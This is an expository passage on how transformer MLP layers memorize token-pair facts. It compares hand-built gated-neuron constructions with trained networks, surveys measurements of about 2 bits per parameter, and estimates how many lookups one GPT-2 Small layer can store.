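Squaring the overlaps separates the real players from the invented ones. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) approximates this square with gated neurons that each multiply two random weighted sums of the input. A neuron's output vector is the sum of all the answer vectors, each weighted by the neuron's activation on that fact's key. Each answer is therefore scaled by the neuron's activation on the input times its activation on the key, and averaging this product over many neurons gives approximately the squared overlap. The MLP construction by Nichani and colleagues uses higher powers, which suppress partial matches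 more strongly. An overlap of ½ becomes 0.25 when squared but about 0.03 when raised to the fifth power.

Garcia and colleagues prove that the correct answer beats every other answer by at least

1 − C · √(F log F / (dD))

where F is the number of facts, d is the number of neurons, D is the width of the vectors and C is a constant. The number of weights therefore only has to grow in proportion to F log F. This matches the minimum if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, because each of the F answers takes about log F bits to specify.

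The formula assumes that keys point in unrelated directions, but keys for pairs that share a token overlap. If 1,000 stored facts begin with "Michael", each has a squared overlap of ¼ with the key for "Michael Jordan". With random answer vectors in 768 dimensions, these facts add a typical error of 0.29 to a token's score, even with an unlimited number of neurons. A million facts with unrelated keys would add only about 0.08. Garcia and colleagues account for this overlap with a penalty that raises the number of weights needed, and reduce it by rescaling the neurons' activations so that common patterns count for less.

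Both groups also compared their constructions with MLPs trained by gradient descent. Their tests used one vector for each fact, but the July 2026 experiments used the sum of two tokens. The gaps in the table therefore aren't directly comparable.

| Construction | Gap to a trained network |
|---|---|
| Dugan and colleagues, all weights from formulas | About 20 times as many weights |
| The same, with the encoder and decoder trained | About 4 times as many weights |
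| Garcia and colleagues, best version without gradient descent | 6 to 10 times as many weights |
| July 2026, labels marked by silent neurons, 90% accuracy | 9.7 times fewer facts |
| The same, with trained output weights | 3.5 times fewer facts |

Nichani et al.'s construction needs 10 to 104 times as many weights as Garcia et al.'s best version. The July 2026 experimenters also adapted Dugan et al.'s method to token pairs. In preliminary results, the adapted method stored more facts than either their hand-coded network or their hybrid, but far fewer than a trained network.

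An MLP inside a transformer also has to score the correct answer well above the others, because attention gives it only an approximate key. In experiments by Garcia and colleagues, an attention layer had to find a key among irrelevant tokens and pass it to an MLP whose weights were fixed. The MLP could get every fact right when given exact keys and still fail in the transformer if the correct answers scored only slightly above the others. A network can therefore probably memorize more facts in isolation than a transformer can use.

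### Two bits per parameter

Several studies have measured how much a trained transformer can memorize. Allen-Zhu and Li found about 2 bits per parameter when a model saw invented biographies 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it saw them 100 times. Morris and colleagues found about 3.6 bits per parameter for random sequences. *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites these results but seems at first to reach a much more optimistic conclusion.

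One-layer transformers were trained to map a subject and a relation to a random object, with each fact shown up to 40,000 times. The width needed to memorize every fact grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. A transformer with a width of 19 memorized 49,920 facts with only 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table.

However, the embedding table grew with the number of facts. These 49,920 facts involved 16,640 subjects and only three relations, so the table had about 316,000 parameters, or 99 per cent of the total. Each subject's vector could store much of the information about its three facts. Counting all the parameters, Basareh and colleagues get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets.

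Another of their experiments is closer to a two-token lookup. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but used fewer subjects, each appearing in many relations.

| Subjects | Relations | Width needed | Total parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,216 | 1 | 6 | 56,000 | 2.2 |
| 96 | 96 | 45 | 34,000 | 1.8 |

The last two columns follow from the study's formula for the number of parameters. In the first row, the relation is always the same, so the lookup depends on only one token. In the second row, every subject occurs with every relation, and about three quarters of the parameters are outside the embedding table. The amount stored per parameter is still similar, so 2 bits is a reasonable figure for lookups that depend on both tokens.

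### An estimate for GPT-2 Small

At 2 bits each, the 4.7 million weights in an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small hold 9.4 million bits. If the next token is equally likely to be any of the 50,257 in the vocabulary, each lookup takes 15.6 bits, so the layer can store

9.4 million / 15.6 ≈ 600,000 lookups.

One layer could store about 200 lookups per neuron, but together these cover only one in 4,200 of the 2.5 billion possible token pairs. All 12 layers could store about 7 million. The total for one layer is below the previous section's bound on chosen ANDs, which assumed 8 bits per weight.

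The figure of 2 bits per weight is an average over whole models that only memorized. GPT-2's MLP layers also do other things, and many pairs occur too rarely in training for the model to memorize them fully. The estimate falls to 300,000 at the 1 bit per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured after 100 repetitions.

Natural text, however, is much more predictable than a random table. If the rest of the model has narrowed the next token to 16 equally likely candidates, the lookup has to supply only 4 bits, and the same layer can store 2.4 million lookups. Similar words can also share entries, since much of what follows "New York" also follows "new york". When Basareh and colleagues made some facts follow from others, such as by making every relation symmetric, the models could be narrower.

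Some facts don't need an AND. Nichani and colleagues study facts in which different relations never share an answer, such as the capitals and presidents of countries. Suppose that "France" raises the scores of Paris and the French president, while "capital" raises the scores of all capitals. Only Paris gets both increases, so it has the highest total score. They prove that attention without an MLP can store facts of this kind. A model therefore needs its MLP capacity mainly for pairs for which adding scores gives the wrong answer.

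The estimate also leaves out the information that a language model's weights must store about which pairs are in the table. In the July 2026 experiments, a network could give any answer for a pair that was not in its table. A language model that has learned what follows "Michael Jordan" must also avoid predicting it after "Michael Duncan".

There are about (eP/F)^F ways to choose F pairs out of P, where e is 2.718, so recording the choice exactly takes about log₂(eP/F) bits per lookup. With P = 2.5 billion, that adds about 14 bits to the 15.6 for the answer and roughly halves the number of lookups. If the layer may mistake one in 100 of the other pairs for pairs in the table, the minimum addition falls to log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits per lookup.

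| What the layer must do, at 2 bits per weight | Bits per lookup | Lookups in one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among 16 likely tokens | 4 | 2.4 million |
| Choose among all tokens | 15.6 | 600,000 |
| Also reject 99% of other pairs | 22.3 | 420,000 |
| Also reject all other pairs | 30.0 | 310,000 |

An error rate of one in 100 would still leave about 25 million false pairs, but most of them would rarely occur in text. A false match also does little harm if other parts of the model already make the predicted token very unlikely.
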